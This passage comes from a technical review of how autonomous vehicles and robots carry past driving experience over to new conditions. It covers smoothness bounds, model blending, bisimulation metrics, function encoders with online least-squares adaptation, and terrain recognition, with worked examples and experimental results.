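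The number of balls grows exponentially with the number of features. Five features at ten levels each make 100,000 conditions. If each condition needs its own ball and an hour of driving, covering them all takes more than 11 years of continuous driving, and a sixth feature raises that to 114 years. If the dynamics change slowly enough for one ball to cover three neighbouring levels of every feature, four balls span each feature and 4⁵ = 1,024 balls cover all the conditions. This saving depends on the smoothness constant, because halving the radius with five features multiplies the number of balls by about 32.

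The lower bound describes the worst case that smoothness allows, and roads are more regular than that. Rain lengthens stopping distances at every junction, whatever the visibility, so a car does not have to learn its effect separately at each one. A method that uses such regularities can avoid the exponential scaling.

### When conditions are mixtures

Modi and colleagues give one example of a helpful regularity. Suppose there are a few base MDPs, and each condition is a known mixture of them:

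T_c(s′ | s, a) = c₁T₁(s′ | s, a) + … + c_dT_d(s′ | s, a),

where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The condition vector now consists of these weights. The base models are unknown, and the software estimates them by linear regression from data gathered under many different mixtures. The bound on poor episodes then grows only as a power of the number of base models. For the junction model, going from five to six base models raises it by about 44%, leaving out logarithmic factors, whereas a sixth ten-level feature multiplies the number of conditions by ten.

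The formula has the same form as the experience filter's weighted average, but its weights are properties of the condition, such as the shares of cautious and aggressive drivers. The filter uses the visited junctions as its base models, and its weights measure only how closely the new condition resembles each one.

In an invented example, 20% of drivers at one junction are aggressive and 18% of all drivers there fail to yield, while at another junction 60% are aggressive and 34% fail to yield. If both junctions mix the same two types of driver, then 10% of cautious drivers and 50% of aggressive ones fail to yield, so the rate at a junction with only aggressive drivers should be 50%. The regression can predict that rate, but any kernel-weighted average of the two junctions stays between 18% and 34%, whatever the length scale. The regression can also return no estimate when the new mixture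 differs from past ones in a direction the data do not cover, whereas kernel weights always produce one.

This requires a much stronger assumption. A car won't know the exact shares of driver types at a junction it has never visited, and heavy traffic may change the behaviour of aggressive drivers as well as their number. Modi and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm depends on the linear model being valid.

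### How wrong can a blend be?

Smoothness gives a limit on the error of a blended transition function. Let T* be the true transition function at the new junction. For any state and action,

‖T_new − T*‖ = ‖Σ wᵢ(Tᵢ − T*)‖ ≤ Σ wᵢ‖Tᵢ − T*‖ ≤ L_p Σ wᵢdᵢ,

where ‖·‖ is the L1 distance. The first step holds because the weights add up to 1. The second is the triangle inequality, and the third applies smoothness to each visited junction. The error is therefore at most the smoothness constant times the weighted average distance. If the visited junctions' own models have estimation errors eᵢ, the limit rises by Σ wᵢeᵢ.

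In the worked example, the average distance is 1.06 at a length scale of 1 and 1.40 at a length scale of 3. With L_p = 0.28, the smallest value consistent with the visited junctions, the limit at a length scale of 1 is about 0.30. The blended estimate of the probability of not yielding is 0.39, but with this limit the true probability could be between 0.24 and 0.54. The car should edge forward if the probability is below one third and wait if it is above, and since the range includes one third, the limit does not determine which to do.

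The same assumption can give a more precise answer. Each visited junction limits the probability at the new one, and the true value must satisfy every limit. The first junction implies a probability of at most 0.44 and the second at least 0.36, so the car should wait. But this conclusion is fragile, because raising L_p from 0.28 to 0.35 lowers the bottom of the range to just below one third.

The derivation also gives a reason to doubt that blending is better than copying. An average distance is never smaller than the shortest distance, so by this measure copying the nearest neighbour is always at least as good as blending, if every junction's model is equally accurate. Blending can do better only through effects that the limit ignores, by averaging out noise in the individual estimates and partly cancelling errors in opposite directions. In the example, one close neighbour has calmer drivers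 than the new junction and the other has heavier traffic, so the first probably understates the risk and the second overstates it. This fits the experiments of Yildiz and colleagues, in which blending and copying were hard to tell apart.

If the dynamics have a well-defined slope, software can use it to correct a borrowed model. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) proves that the corrected model's error is at most proportional to the square of the distance between conditions, so halving the distance cuts this limit to a quarter. The limit is much tighter than one proportional to distance when the distance is small, but it can be looser when the distance is large. It also requires the slope to change gradually.

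### From a wrong model to a worse drive

A much better blend might have an L1 error of at most 0.05 per step, with the car planning 20 steps ahead and rewards between 0 and 1. The model then misplaces at most 0.025 of the probability at each step, because the L1 error counts misplaced probability twice, once where it is missing and once where it is added. After t steps, at most 0.025t is misplaced.

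The expected reward at step t is therefore wrong by at most 0.025t. Averaging over steps 0 to 19 gives a maximum error of 0.025 × 9.5 = 0.2375 in the value of any one policy. A planner may overrate the policy it chooses and underrate the best one, each by up to this amount, so the loss in value is at most 0.475. Because the state stays "crashed" after a crash, the probability of a crash within 20 steps may differ from the model's figure by up to 20 × 0.025 = 0.5. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves that, in general, this gap is at most the number of steps times the per-step error, and never more than 1.

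Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, confirm the derivation and improve on it. Their derivation of the standard limit for a finite number of steps gives the same 0.2375 and 0.475. But adding up the errors counts some probability as misplaced more than once. Lobel and Parr instead track how much probability remains in the right place, and at least 0.975 of it stays there after each step. This lowers the loss limit to 0.411 and the limit on the gap in crash probability to 1 − 0.975²⁰, or 0.397. The version that Modi and colleagues use gives 20 × 0.05 = 1, which is uninformative because values between 0 and 1 cannot differ by more than 1.

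A possible loss of 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1 shows only that an overall error of 0.05 doesn't rule out bad driving. It isn't evidence that the car would drive badly. For example, if the blend misjudges whether a distant car is 80 or 90 metres away, the error may not make the driving any worse.

The worst case is realistic, however. Lobel and Parr use two simple MDPs to prove that their limit for a single policy can be reached. In one, the agent stays forever in a state with reward 1. In the other, it has a small chance at each step of falling permanently into a state with reward 0. The first corresponds to a planner's model that omits a 2.5% crash risk at each step, and the second to the real road. Two blends with the same L1 error can therefore differ completely in safety, depending on whether the error is in a harmless transition or in the one that leads to a collision. To guarantee that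 the crash probability over 20 steps is wrong by no more than one in a thousand, the L1 error per step would have to be at most 0.0001, 500 times smaller than in the example. It makes more sense for developers to measure errors on the transitions that lead to collisions than to reduce the overall error.

All of these limits also assume that the car can see the full state. A car whose view is blocked by a parked van has to act on a belief about what is hidden, and the limits don't cover errors in that belief.

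### Where smoothness breaks

Smoothness holds for some constant on any finite list of conditions, so what matters is how large that constant has to be. One abrupt change makes it large everywhere. Suppose the friction coefficient of a wet road drops from 0.5 to 0.1 as the temperature falls from 1°C to −1°C and the water freezes. The braking distance from 50 km/h, excluding reaction time, then rises from about 20 metres to about 98. A constant large enough to allow this change would also rule out pooling data from 15°C and 17°C, where nothing relevant changes.

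A kernel that ignores the jump would do worse. For a wet road at −1°C, past drives at 1°C and −3°C are equally distant, so the blended estimate of the car's chance of stopping in 20 metres is 50%. Describing the road surface as dry, wet or icy instead of by temperature avoids this, provided that the car can detect which it is and the kernel treats icy and wet roads as very different. Temperature alone would also not be enough because a dry road at −1°C may have good grip. Da Silva and colleagues solved a similar problem with their dart-throwing arm by sorting the tasks into groups before fitting a smooth relationship within each.

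Even a gradual change in the dynamics can produce an abrupt change in the outcome. With a friction coefficient of 0.7, a car braking from 50 km/h stops in about 14 metres, and at 0.6 it needs about 16. If a van is standing 15 metres ahead, the car stops in time at 0.7 and hits the van at 0.6. *Stepsize Learning for Policy Gradient Methods in Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Sabbioni, Corda and Restelli, 2023) describes the same problem in a simulated game of minigolf. The ball's motion changes smoothly with friction and putter length, but a shot that stops short scores −1 and one that overshoots scores −100. This jump breaks a condition of the paper's guarantee that similar tasks give similar returns. The paper's method, which learns how large each update to a policy should be, still did well in the game, so it can work well even where the guarantee doesn't hold.

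A school bus extending its stop arm is a harder case for software that compares descriptions of scenes. In the United States, the arm generally means that traffic must stop while children get on or off. The right action changes from passing to stopping, even though almost everything else about the road is the same as it was a second earlier. If the arm is only one of twenty features in the description, a bus with its arm out matches a bus with its arm in almost perfectly. Developers can make the distance between the two so large that the software never applies experience from one to the other, but they have to know beforehand that the arm matters this much.

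*Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Machado and colleagues, 2021) tested a similar situation in a simple video game. The agent had to jump over red obstacles but run into green ones. A common technique for improving generalisation randomly alters the colours and textures of training images, so that the agent learns to ignore them. This helped in the original game, where colour was irrelevant. In the red and green version, it worsened generalisation to new red obstacles, because it had trained the agent to ignore the colour that determined whether to jump.

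A description of driving conditions that omits the date can miss a change in traffic law. Suppose a city bans right turns on red from the first of the month. The junction, weather and traffic are the same as the day before, so the distance between the two conditions is zero, yet yesterday's policy is now illegal. No smoothness constant allows the right policy to change when the distance is zero. The experience filter helps here because it stores transition functions rather than policies. Developers can add a penalty for the banned turn to the reward and solve the model again, keeping everything the car has learned about how traffic moves. This works only if other drivers behave as before. If the law also changes their behaviour, as a lower speed limit is meant to, some of the stored transition probabilities are out of date.

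### Comparing conditions by their consequences

These failures all occur because the distance depends on how conditions look, not on what they require of the driver. Cho and colleagues instead take a policy trained in one condition, run it in another, and measure how much performance it loses.

They prove that smooth dynamics are sufficient for a small loss but not necessary. In their counterexample, two conditions differ as much as possible, but only in a state that the policy never visits, so the difference adds no loss. Similarly, how the road behaves at 100 km/h doesn't matter for a car that never exceeds 30 km/h. They also show that transfer can work in only one direction. A policy trained among aggressive drivers may merely be slow among cautious ones, while one trained among cautious drivers causes crashes among aggressive ones. An ordinary distance can't express this because it is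 the same in both directions.

Cho and colleagues acknowledge that their measure also has a limitation. It compares a policy with its own performance in its home condition, so a policy can show little or no loss and still drive badly, for example if the car never leaves the stop line in either condition.

In their experiments, the policies often worked over long, thin regions of the space of conditions. One task was to balance a pole on a moving cart, with 400 combinations of pole length and cart mass. In the case they illustrate, the mass could change a great deal without much loss. When the researchers measured the loss at every combination, policies from 31 of them were enough to cover all 400 within the tolerance. When they instead covered the space with balls of estimated radius, they needed 229. For a mass on a damped spring with 10,000 settings, the numbers were 4 and 139. Most of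 the difference came from the shape of the balls and from having to size each one for the direction in which loss rises fastest. A kernel with a single length scale also treats every direction alike, so giving each feature its own scale could make much better use of past driving.

However, the measurements take a lot of computation. For the spring, checking one candidate source at every setting took 300,000 evaluations, and estimating a radius took about 46,500. For the pole, the researchers trained five policies for each of the 400 combinations, with a million steps per policy.

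Bisimulation metrics compare conditions without running a particular policy. Ferns and colleagues introduced them in 2004 to measure the similarity of states within one MDP. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, developed a version for two different MDPs:

d(s, s′) = max over actions a of { |R₁(s, a) − R₂(s′, a)| + γ W(T₁(· | s, a), T₂(· | s′, a)) }

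W is the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one probability distribution into the other. Movement here is the amount of probability moved times the distance d between the two states, so d is defined in terms of itself. Software computes d by starting from zero and reapplying the formula until the values converge. Two states are close if every action earns a similar reward in both and leads to states that are also close.

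If a policy that was optimal at the old junction is transferred to the new one, its loss there is at most 2/(1 − γ) times the largest such distance between matched states. With a discount γ of 0.95, which corresponds to looking about 20 steps ahead, the multiplier is 40. Since total rewards can reach 20 on this scale, the limit is informative only if every distance is below 0.5.

Two junctions with 192 states each give 36,864 pairs of states, so with three actions, each round requires solving more than 110,000 rearrangement problems. Tao and colleagues also give the number of observations that is enough to estimate the distances from data. It is about 10 billion for each state-action pair, for an error of at most 1 with 95% confidence and the same discount. Their experiments used random MDPs with 20 states and five actions.

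Those experiments also included an earlier measure of similarity between whole MDPs, which Song and colleagues had based on a modified bisimulation metric and used to improve policy transfer. It did not bound the actual loss, whereas Tao and colleagues' proven bound held throughout. The earlier measure may still help developers choose between sources, but they could not cite it as evidence that a transfer is safe.

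Bisimulation can also separate situations that call for the same driving. A car waits longer and collects less reward at a busy junction than at a quiet one, even if the right response to a given gap is the same at both. Agarwal and colleagues therefore replace the difference in rewards with the difference between the best actions. In their policy similarity metric, two states are close if the best actions are similar there and in the states that follow. They prove that if an agent always copies the best action from the closest known state, its difference from the best policy is bounded, and the bound shrinks to zero as the distance between the states does.

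Computing this distance requires the best policy for the new condition, which the car lacks. Agarwal and colleagues therefore compute the metric only between training tasks, then train a network to recognise the same kind of similarity in new images. Their main test was the jumping game, with obstacles in 26 positions and floors at 11 heights. They trained on 18 of the 286 combinations and tested on the rest. When the training tasks were spread widely, the method combined with altered images solved 87% of the test tasks, compared with 51% for altered images alone and 41% when a bisimulation metric replaced policy similarity. When the training tasks were bunched together, it solved 52%, nearly all of them close to the training tasks. Computing the metric takes little computation in the game because the game is deterministic, but traffic is not, and the researchers describe efficient approximation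 for random environments as an open problem.

Cho and colleagues' direct measurement is practical in simulation for a small set of junctions. The 18 kinds of junction that Yildiz and colleagues used give 306 ordered pairs, which would take about 31,000 runs at 101 runs per pair. A developer could use the results to check, for example, whether performance drops more when moving from normal to aggressive drivers than from medium to high traffic, and set the distances between condition vectors accordingly. Five features at ten levels each give 10 billion pairs, so developers would have to measure a sample and predict the rest from the descriptions, which again assumes some smoothness.

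## How can a vehicle work out while driving which past conditions the present one resembles?

A car can get a junction's layout from a map or its cameras before it arrives. Grip is harder to determine in advance, because asphalt can look similar whether it is dry, damp or covered in clear ice, and maps don't show current friction. The vehicle has to infer such conditions by comparing its current motion with its motion on surfaces it has driven before.

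### Networks with a memory of recent motion

In 2019, a Stanford group used a neural network to predict a car's motion from a short sequence of past states and control inputs. The network has no direct input for road friction, but it can infer friction from the car's response, since a car that turns less than usual for a given steering angle is probably on a slippery surface. According to Stanford News' *Stanford autonomous car learns to handle unknown conditions*, the training data came from a Californian racetrack, an icy test track near the Arctic Circle and 200,000 trajectories generated with a physics model.

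On the racetrack, the car drove about as well with the network as with a physics-based controller that was given the track conditions in advance. In simulation, the network did better on both high- and low-friction roads, with the largest advantage when the two were mixed. Spielberg (2022), in *Leveraging ML for Vehicle Control in Academia and Industry*, attributes the physics model's poor results on mixed data to its single set of parameters, which ends up averaging the two surfaces. In a follow-up, a controller using such a network kept a car within 20 centimetres of its path as it raced on ice. The researchers stressed that the network performs poorly in conditions outside its experience.

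Abdulquddos added a context module to a driving network. The module uses an LSTM, a network with memory, to summarise what has happened so far, while a skill module reacts to the present state. In training, the simulated car's torque or steering response varied between 85% and 115% of normal. The test used a wider range and a track with sharper bends. The network with both modules got much closer to its destination than one with only the skill module, which probably crashed in many of the test settings. A network with only the context module got about as far as the full one but steered less smoothly. Wheel friction made almost no difference to driving in preliminary runs of this set-up, so the main experiments left it out.

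### Function encoders

In these networks, the comparison with past conditions happens somewhere inside the network, where an engineer cannot easily inspect it. A function encoder makes the comparison explicit. It describes every surface as a weighted sum of a few shared functions:

f(x, u) = α₁g₁(x, u) + α₂g₂(x, u) + … + αₖgₖ(x, u)

Here f is the change in state x when the vehicle applies the control u. The basis functions g₁ to gₖ are neural networks that stay the same on every surface, and the weights α₁ to αₖ describe the particular surface.

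Ingebrand, Thorpe and Topcu (2025), in *Function Encoders*, train the basis functions on data from many past conditions. For each condition, the software finds the weights that make the current basis functions best fit the data, and measures the remaining error. It then adjusts the basis functions to reduce the average error across conditions, and repeats. The basis functions stay fixed after training, so on a new surface the software has to find only the weights, typically eight numbers, instead of retraining a network with many thousands of parameters.

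It finds them by least squares, which means choosing the weights that minimise the sum of the squared prediction errors. If G is a table with one row per measurement and one column per basis function, and y lists the measured changes, the solution is

α = (GᵀG)⁻¹Gᵀy.

An invented example with two basis functions shows how this works. Let u be the position of the brake pedal, from 0 to 1, and let the model predict deceleration in metres per second squared. The first function is g₁ = 8u, so braking harder always slows the car more, as on dry asphalt. The second, g₂, also equals 8u until u = 0.25, then stays at 2, as on snow, where the tyres start to slide. Real basis functions do not usually correspond to one surface each. The car brakes three times on an unfamiliar wet road.

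| Pedal | g₁ | g₂ | Measured deceleration | Fitted deceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4 | 2 | 3.1 | 3.05 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 2 | 3.9 | 4.00 |
| 1.00 | 8 | 2 | 5.0 | 4.95 |

Least squares gives weights of 0.475 and 0.575, so the wet road behaves like a mixture of roughly equal parts dry asphalt and snow.

These weights add up to slightly more than 1, which is impossible for the experience filter's kernel weights. Weights may also be negative. For example, weights of −0.1 and 1.1 give a deceleration of 2 at a quarter of the pedal's travel and only 1.4 at full pedal. This describes a surface on which the wheels lock and braking harder slows the car less, which no average of the other two surfaces could reproduce.

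Ingebrand and colleagues distinguish three cases. The new condition may be an average of past ones, a weighted sum of them that is not an average, or something no weighted sum can express. Clear ice that never allows deceleration above 1 m/s² belongs to the last case in this example. Weights of −1/6 and 7/6 give the correct deceleration for very gentle braking and at full pedal, but twice the true value at a quarter of the pedal's travel. In their experiments, function encoders roughly matched other methods on averages and beat them in the other two cases. Function encoders can still fail on a new surface, because a finite set of basis functions can leave out the feature that matters there.

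The data also have to be informative. Suppose the car has only braked gently, with the pedal at 0.1 and 0.2. The two basis functions give the same output at those settings, so any two weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. Practical versions of least squares add a small penalty on large weights, which selects 0.5 and 0.5. The model then predicts 5 m/s² at full pedal and a stopping distance from 50 km/h of about 19 metres. If the road is covered in snow, the car needs 48 metres, even though the model's predictions were perfect until the car braked hard.

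### Updating the weights during the drive

Least squares as described needs a batch of data from a single surface, but roads change without notice. Recursive least squares updates the weights after every measurement:

αₜ = αₜ₋₁ + Kₜ(yₜ − Φₜαₜ₋₁)

Φₜ holds the outputs of the basis functions for the latest measurement, so the bracketed term is the latest prediction error. The gain Kₜ determines how far that error moves each weight. It depends on a covariance matrix, which records how uncertain each weight is. The gain shrinks as evidence accumulates, and without correction it would become so small that the weights hardly moved when the surface changed. A forgetting factor γ, slightly below 1, prevents this by inflating the uncertainty at every step. A measurement n steps old counts γⁿ times as much as a new one. With γ = 0.98 and ten measurements a second, a measurement loses half its influence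 in about 3.4 seconds.

Suppose the car in the example now drives from the wet road onto snow and brakes fully three times, slowing at 2 m/s² each time. Without forgetting, its prediction for full braking falls from 4.95 to 2.84. With γ = 0.5, which discounts old data far faster than a real system would, it falls to 2.23.

Forgetting can make the estimates unreliable on long, uneventful stretches. Driving straight at constant speed for a minute provides almost no information about grip, yet with γ = 0.98 the algorithm keeps discounting earlier data. After 600 such steps, the variance of whatever the data left undetermined has grown about 180,000-fold, and one noisy reading could then make the weights badly wrong. Engineers can pause the forgetting when the data carry little information, or cap the uncertainty.

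### Tests on simulated and real ice

In *Online Adaptation of Terrain-Aware Dynamics for Planning in Unstructured Environments*, Ward, Etter and colleagues (2025) used the batch version on a simulated Warthog, a wheeled off-road robot. They set up eight surfaces between pavement and ice and recorded about 15 minutes of driving on each. They kept two surfaces out of training, one in the middle of the range and one more slippery than any training surface. They compared the method with a non-adapting neural ODE, a network that outputs the state's rate of change and adds it up over time.

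The function encoder predicted better than the neural ODE on both unseen surfaces, and half a second of data was enough for it to be more accurate on the next step. Both models did worse on the extra-slippery surface than on the middle one. Over four trials of driving between trees on the extra-slippery surface, the robot had no collisions when using the function encoder and 11 when using the neural ODE. The difference is large, but a model that cannot adapt is a weak baseline on an unseen surface.

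The same group's *Zero to Autonomy in Real-Time* (Ward, Etter and colleagues, 2025) added recursive least squares and stronger baselines. One baseline was a function encoder with weights fitted beforehand to 100 measurements from the test surface, data that a robot arriving there would not have. The others were the fixed neural ODE and MAML, which trains a network so that a few further training steps adapt it to a new task.

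In the simulator, each adaptive model received one new measurement at a time and predicted the next 15 steps, or 1.5 seconds. On unseen ice, the recursive version started with all its weights at zero and reached about the same error as the fitted function encoder within five seconds. The neural ODE and MAML accumulated large, almost identical errors. The researchers acknowledge that MAML is not designed to learn from single measurements, but even when they gave it stores of up to 100 measurements on a simpler test system, it improved on the fixed network by only 4%. In an example run through a simulated town with patches of ice, the robot completed its route with recursive updates and hit obstacles with MAML. The researchers give no collision counts for this comparison.

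The results on hardware were less clear. The robot, a small wheeled machine called a Jackal, had 15 to 19 minutes of recorded driving on each of six surfaces. On four representative surfaces, MAML had the largest errors of the four models. At an ice rink, the researchers laid a patch of turf on the ice and had the robot drive around cardboard boxes. As the surface alternated, the recursive model had lower errors than MAML and the neural ODE, but the robot stayed under control with all three.

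The controller partly explains this. At each step it uses the learned model to simulate many control sequences, combines them with more weight on the better ones, carries out the first action and starts again. At low speed, replanning ten times a second corrects many errors before they matter. Ward and colleagues expect faster adaptation to help more at higher speeds, but have not tested this. The training recordings also included ice and turf, so the rink test showed that the robot could quickly recognise familiar surfaces, but did not test it on an unseen one.

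Computing time was also an obstacle. One prediction took 2.5 milliseconds with the function encoder and about 0.4 milliseconds with MAML. To compute fast enough on the Jackal, the researchers cut the number of basis functions from eight to three and the number of simulated control sequences from 3,000 to 100.

### When frequent updates make driving worse

In one experiment, updating more often unexpectedly made performance worse. *VertiAdaptor* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) extended function encoders to rough ground by also giving the basis functions the height and appearance of the terrain under the vehicle. Finding the weights took about 0.31 seconds, compared with 1.7 for retraining a neural ODE and 11 for MAML. On ground of medium height, its prediction error was 23.9% lower than the neural ODE's, but on the highest ground MAML was about 3% more accurate.

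The researchers then compared fitting the weights once in each new environment with refitting them every five seconds from recent driving. On low ground, both versions succeeded in all five trials. The single fit succeeded three times on medium ground and four times on high ground, while the refitted version succeeded twice and once. Xu and colleagues explain that the refitted weights suited the surface the vehicle had just left and could be badly wrong for the one it was entering.

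The single fit used data from all over the environment, so it was in effect an average of everything the vehicle was about to meet. A car on a new road would not have that advantage. Five trials per setting are also few. Even so, the explanation applies to any method that estimates grip from recent motion. An estimate made on dry road is most wrong just after the car has driven onto ice, when a wrong estimate is most dangerous.

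### Starting from the experience of other vehicles

If every weight starts at zero, the model predicts that the vehicle will not move, whatever the controls do, until data correct it. *VertiAKD* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to choose better starting weights, using experience from other vehicles as well as other terrain.

First, an encoder network turns each short stretch of driving into a point in a shared space. Its input is 64 successive movements, the height and appearance of the ground under the vehicle and, if known, the vehicle's mass, tyre friction and suspension stiffness. Training pulls together the points for stretches in which the same vehicle drove on similar terrain, and pushes apart those that differ in vehicle, terrain or both. The software then sorts the points into clusters, each representing one way that vehicles and ground interact.

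A new vehicle drives for about a minute, and the stretches of that drive form a small cloud of points. The software measures the sliced Wasserstein distance from this cloud to each cluster. The ordinary Wasserstein distance, which the bisimulation metric uses, is slow to compute in many dimensions. The sliced version projects both sets of points onto many lines and averages the distances along them, which is quick because finding the distance on a line only requires sorting the points.

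Each cluster gets a weight inversely proportional to its squared distance. For one new vehicle, the three selected clusters were at distances of 3.04, 3.87 and 4.53. If only these three are counted, their weights are 0.48, 0.30 and 0.22. The software fits function-encoder weights to each cluster's data, blends them in these proportions and uses the result as its starting model. It then corrects the model during the drive using recursive least squares.

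A function encoder is linear in its weights, so blending the weights is the same as blending the predictions. The starting model is therefore an average, like the blend in the experience filter, and only the later corrections can take it beyond the range of past experience. Neither blend shows when even the closest past condition is very different from the present one.

Xu and colleagues tested the starting model, before any online correction, on three simulated vehicles that were not in the training fleet. The table shows the mean squared error over 64 predicted steps, with mass and suspension stiffness given as multiples of the standard vehicle's.

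| Mass, tyre friction, suspension stiffness | Blended start | Closest cluster alone | Model trained on 400 trajectories from this vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.75, 1.2 | 0.144 | 0.201 | 0.045 |
| 1.6, 0.80, 1.6 | 0.055 | 0.084 | 0.025 |
| 0.6, 0.70, 0.8 | 0.098 | 0.100 | 0.042 |

The reported gain of up to 34.52% comes from the second row, where blending beat copying the closest cluster. In the third row the gain was only 2%. The closest cluster was the best single choice every time, so the distance is useful for choosing which cluster to copy. A model trained on 400 of the vehicle's own trajectories had less than half the blend's error, but the blend needed only three trajectories.

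The other headline figure, 94.43%, is the reduction in error relative to AnyCar, a general model of vehicle dynamics developed mainly for flat ground. AnyCar's error was 2.586 with three trajectories from the new vehicle and still 2.546 with 400. It was evidently the wrong kind of model for this terrain, so beating it by a wide margin proves little. The 56.36% reduction relative to MAML, which also used three trajectories, is more informative.

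The driving trials compared the starting model with and without online correction. In a simulated environment that had supplied training data, both versions completed all five runs, with maximum deviations from the path of 0.94 metres with correction and 1.40 metres without. In an unseen environment, the corrected version completed three of five runs, while the uncorrected version completed none. The maximum deviation in the three successful runs still averaged 4.72 metres.

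The physical trials used vehicles a tenth of full size. The training fleet had four configurations, including one with tracks and one with a heavy load, and the new vehicle pulled a trailer, which none of the others did. It completed all five runs with correction and three of five without. If correction made no difference, chance would produce a split at least this favourable about 22% of the time; for the result in the unseen simulated environment, the figure is 8%. The vehicle did better with correction in both settings, but there were too few runs to measure the benefit. The physical trials also used a motion-capture system, which cars on public roads don't have, to measure the vehicle's position 100 times a second.

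Xu and colleagues consider the method less suitable for mud, sand and snow, where the wheels change the ground. To address this, *NeSAM* (2026) combines a learned model with equations for how wheels and soil interact, and adjusts the soil properties in those equations during the drive.

### Estimating a hidden condition directly

Other methods train a network to estimate the condition from recent motion and pass that estimate directly to the policy. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) developed the best-known version, Rapid Motor Adaptation (*RMA*), for a four-legged robot.

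Training takes place in simulation and has two phases. In the first, the policy receives 17 facts about the simulated world that a real robot could not observe, including friction, payload and motor strength. A network compresses these into eight numbers, and the policy learns to walk using them. In the second, an adaptation module learns to estimate the eight numbers from the last half second of states and actions. The real robot uses this module, which updates its estimate ten times a second while the policy acts 100 times a second.

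The estimate does not have to be physically correct. If low friction and weak motors require the same change in gait, the module does not need to distinguish between them. The real robot walked on sand, mud and hiking trails without a failure, although its training had not included ground that sinks. It succeeded in 70% of trials walking down a flight of steps on a trail and in 80% of trials crossing piles of cement and pebbles. The researchers still write that training should cover the range of situations the robot will meet, and their training range was very wide, with friction coefficients from 0.05 to 4.5.

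Half a second is much faster than the five seconds recursive least squares took on simulated ice. But a walking robot constantly tests its grip by pushing against the ground with every step, while a car cruising in a straight line does not. The approach also needs a simulator that varies the right properties, whereas a function encoder can learn from recordings that don't include friction measurements.

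Mistakes are also easier to detect with a function encoder, because it predicts the vehicle's next movement and the software can check each estimate a moment later. The eight numbers don't predict anything that can be measured directly, and a poor estimate leads to a poor action. In *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots*, Kumar, Li and colleagues (2022) found that poor estimates were a problem for two-legged robots, which fall more easily. The policy had learned to rely on perfect estimates and could perform badly with imperfect ones, so they trained it further on the module's actual output.

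### Terrain that looks new but feels familiar

A surface can look unfamiliar and still behave like one the vehicle knows. Karnan, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Wait, That Feels Familiar*, use this in PATERN, a method for choosing where to go rather than predicting motion. An operator ranks a few known terrains, for instance concrete above grass above marble rocks, and PATERN works out where a new terrain belongs in that ranking. The robot then plans paths that favour higher-ranked terrains.

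The software scores the ground once from its appearance and once from its feel, which is measured by two seconds of data on the body's rotation and vertical acceleration, the movement of the joints and how far the feet sink in. The two scores agree on known terrain, so when they differ, the terrain probably looks unfamiliar. The software then finds the known terrain with the most similar feel. If the distance between the two is below 1.0, the new terrain takes the known terrain's rank, and the software retrains its vision to recognise the new terrain by sight. Pebble paving, for example, felt like concrete and took its rank.

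The threshold of 1.0 comes from training, where the objective is to place samples of different terrains at least 1.0 further apart than two samples of the same terrain. Karnan and colleagues report that the threshold works well in practice, but it does not correspond to any particular difference in friction. A developer using such a threshold for safety would have to measure how much grip can vary within it.

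The trials used Spot, a four-legged robot, on a university campus by day and night. All the original training data came from sunny days. On a route with pebble paving, the share of the distance on the operator's preferred terrain rose after retraining from 94.1% to 100% by day and from 71.6% to 98.2% at night. A rival method trained on labelled daytime examples of the new terrains reached 100% by day but only 71.7% at night. Each retrained version had already learned from driving in the test environment, so these figures measure how well the robot learns a place after one visit. On a three-mile trail, with about five minutes of extra data, the robot needed one terrain-related intervention in an hour.

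Karnan and colleagues state two limits. The robot must have already met terrain with a similar feel, and it must physically travel over the new terrain, which may be unsafe. In a car, smooth ice also gives the same quiet ride as smooth asphalt until the driver brakes or turns, so a match based mainly on vibration could rank ice as highly as the best road surface available.

### Touching the surface before recognising it

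All these methods can identify a surface only after the car has driven onto it. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 7 metres in half a second and 69 metres in five seconds, so it would cross a 20-metre patch of ice on a bridge before the slower estimate had settled. Ward and colleagues call their method inherently reactive for this reason, and note that steady, straight driving gives it little information. A car could test its brakes briefly while the road is clear, but in the braking example it would learn nothing until the pedal passed a quarter of its travel, which is where the tyres start to slide on snow.

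A vehicle that adapts after reaching a slippery surface can still avoid a crash if the change in friction is mild. *AD-MPCC* (2026) tested four controllers on a simulated racetrack where the friction coefficient varied between 0.7 and 1.2. Three controllers, with fixed or only partly adaptive models, crashed at the first slippery segment, where the coefficient was 0.75. The fully adaptive controller completed the lap. However, a coefficient of 0.75 is typical of ordinary dry road, and the drop from there to ice, at 0.1, is far larger than the changes in this test.

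A vehicle can instead estimate grip by looking ahead. *Structured Perception Representations for Off-road Dynamics Learning* (2026) combines the vehicle's recent motion with an overhead map of the terrain in front to predict how it will move on ground it has not reached. *VLM-CASE* (2026) uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, to adjust a car's safety margins to the scene. On simulated snow with a friction coefficient of 0.2, the car stayed in its lane in every run when it adapted to the friction, but in only half of the runs when it did not. Snow is easy to see, but clear ice can look like a wet road, for which the same study used a coefficient of 0.4.

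An error of that size matters because safety software may assume the grip estimate is correct. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) describes a filter that overrides a controller before the car can leave the track. The filter worked on 11 unseen tracks at every grip level tested, but in those tests it received the correct grip. Even then, grip was harder to generalise over than track shape. The car was up to 0.45 m/s slower with the general filter than with one made for a single grip level, and 0.09 m/s slower than with one made for a single track.

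A car that overestimates grip may be unable to stop, while one that underestimates it is merely slow, yet least squares penalises both errors equally. *Online Constraint Optimization-Based Indirect-Adaptive Robust Control for Autonomous Vehicles with Unknown Friction* (2026) adds a monitor that responds when the data no longer fit the model. It stops the learning and lowers the force that the planner assumes the tyres can provide. In simulations with friction from 0.2 to 1.05, the car still took 24.4% less time than with a controller that was always cautious. Developers could adapt this idea to a function encoder by lowering the estimated grip after one bad prediction and raising it only after several informative good ones.

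## Does retrieving remembered situations help a language-model driver?

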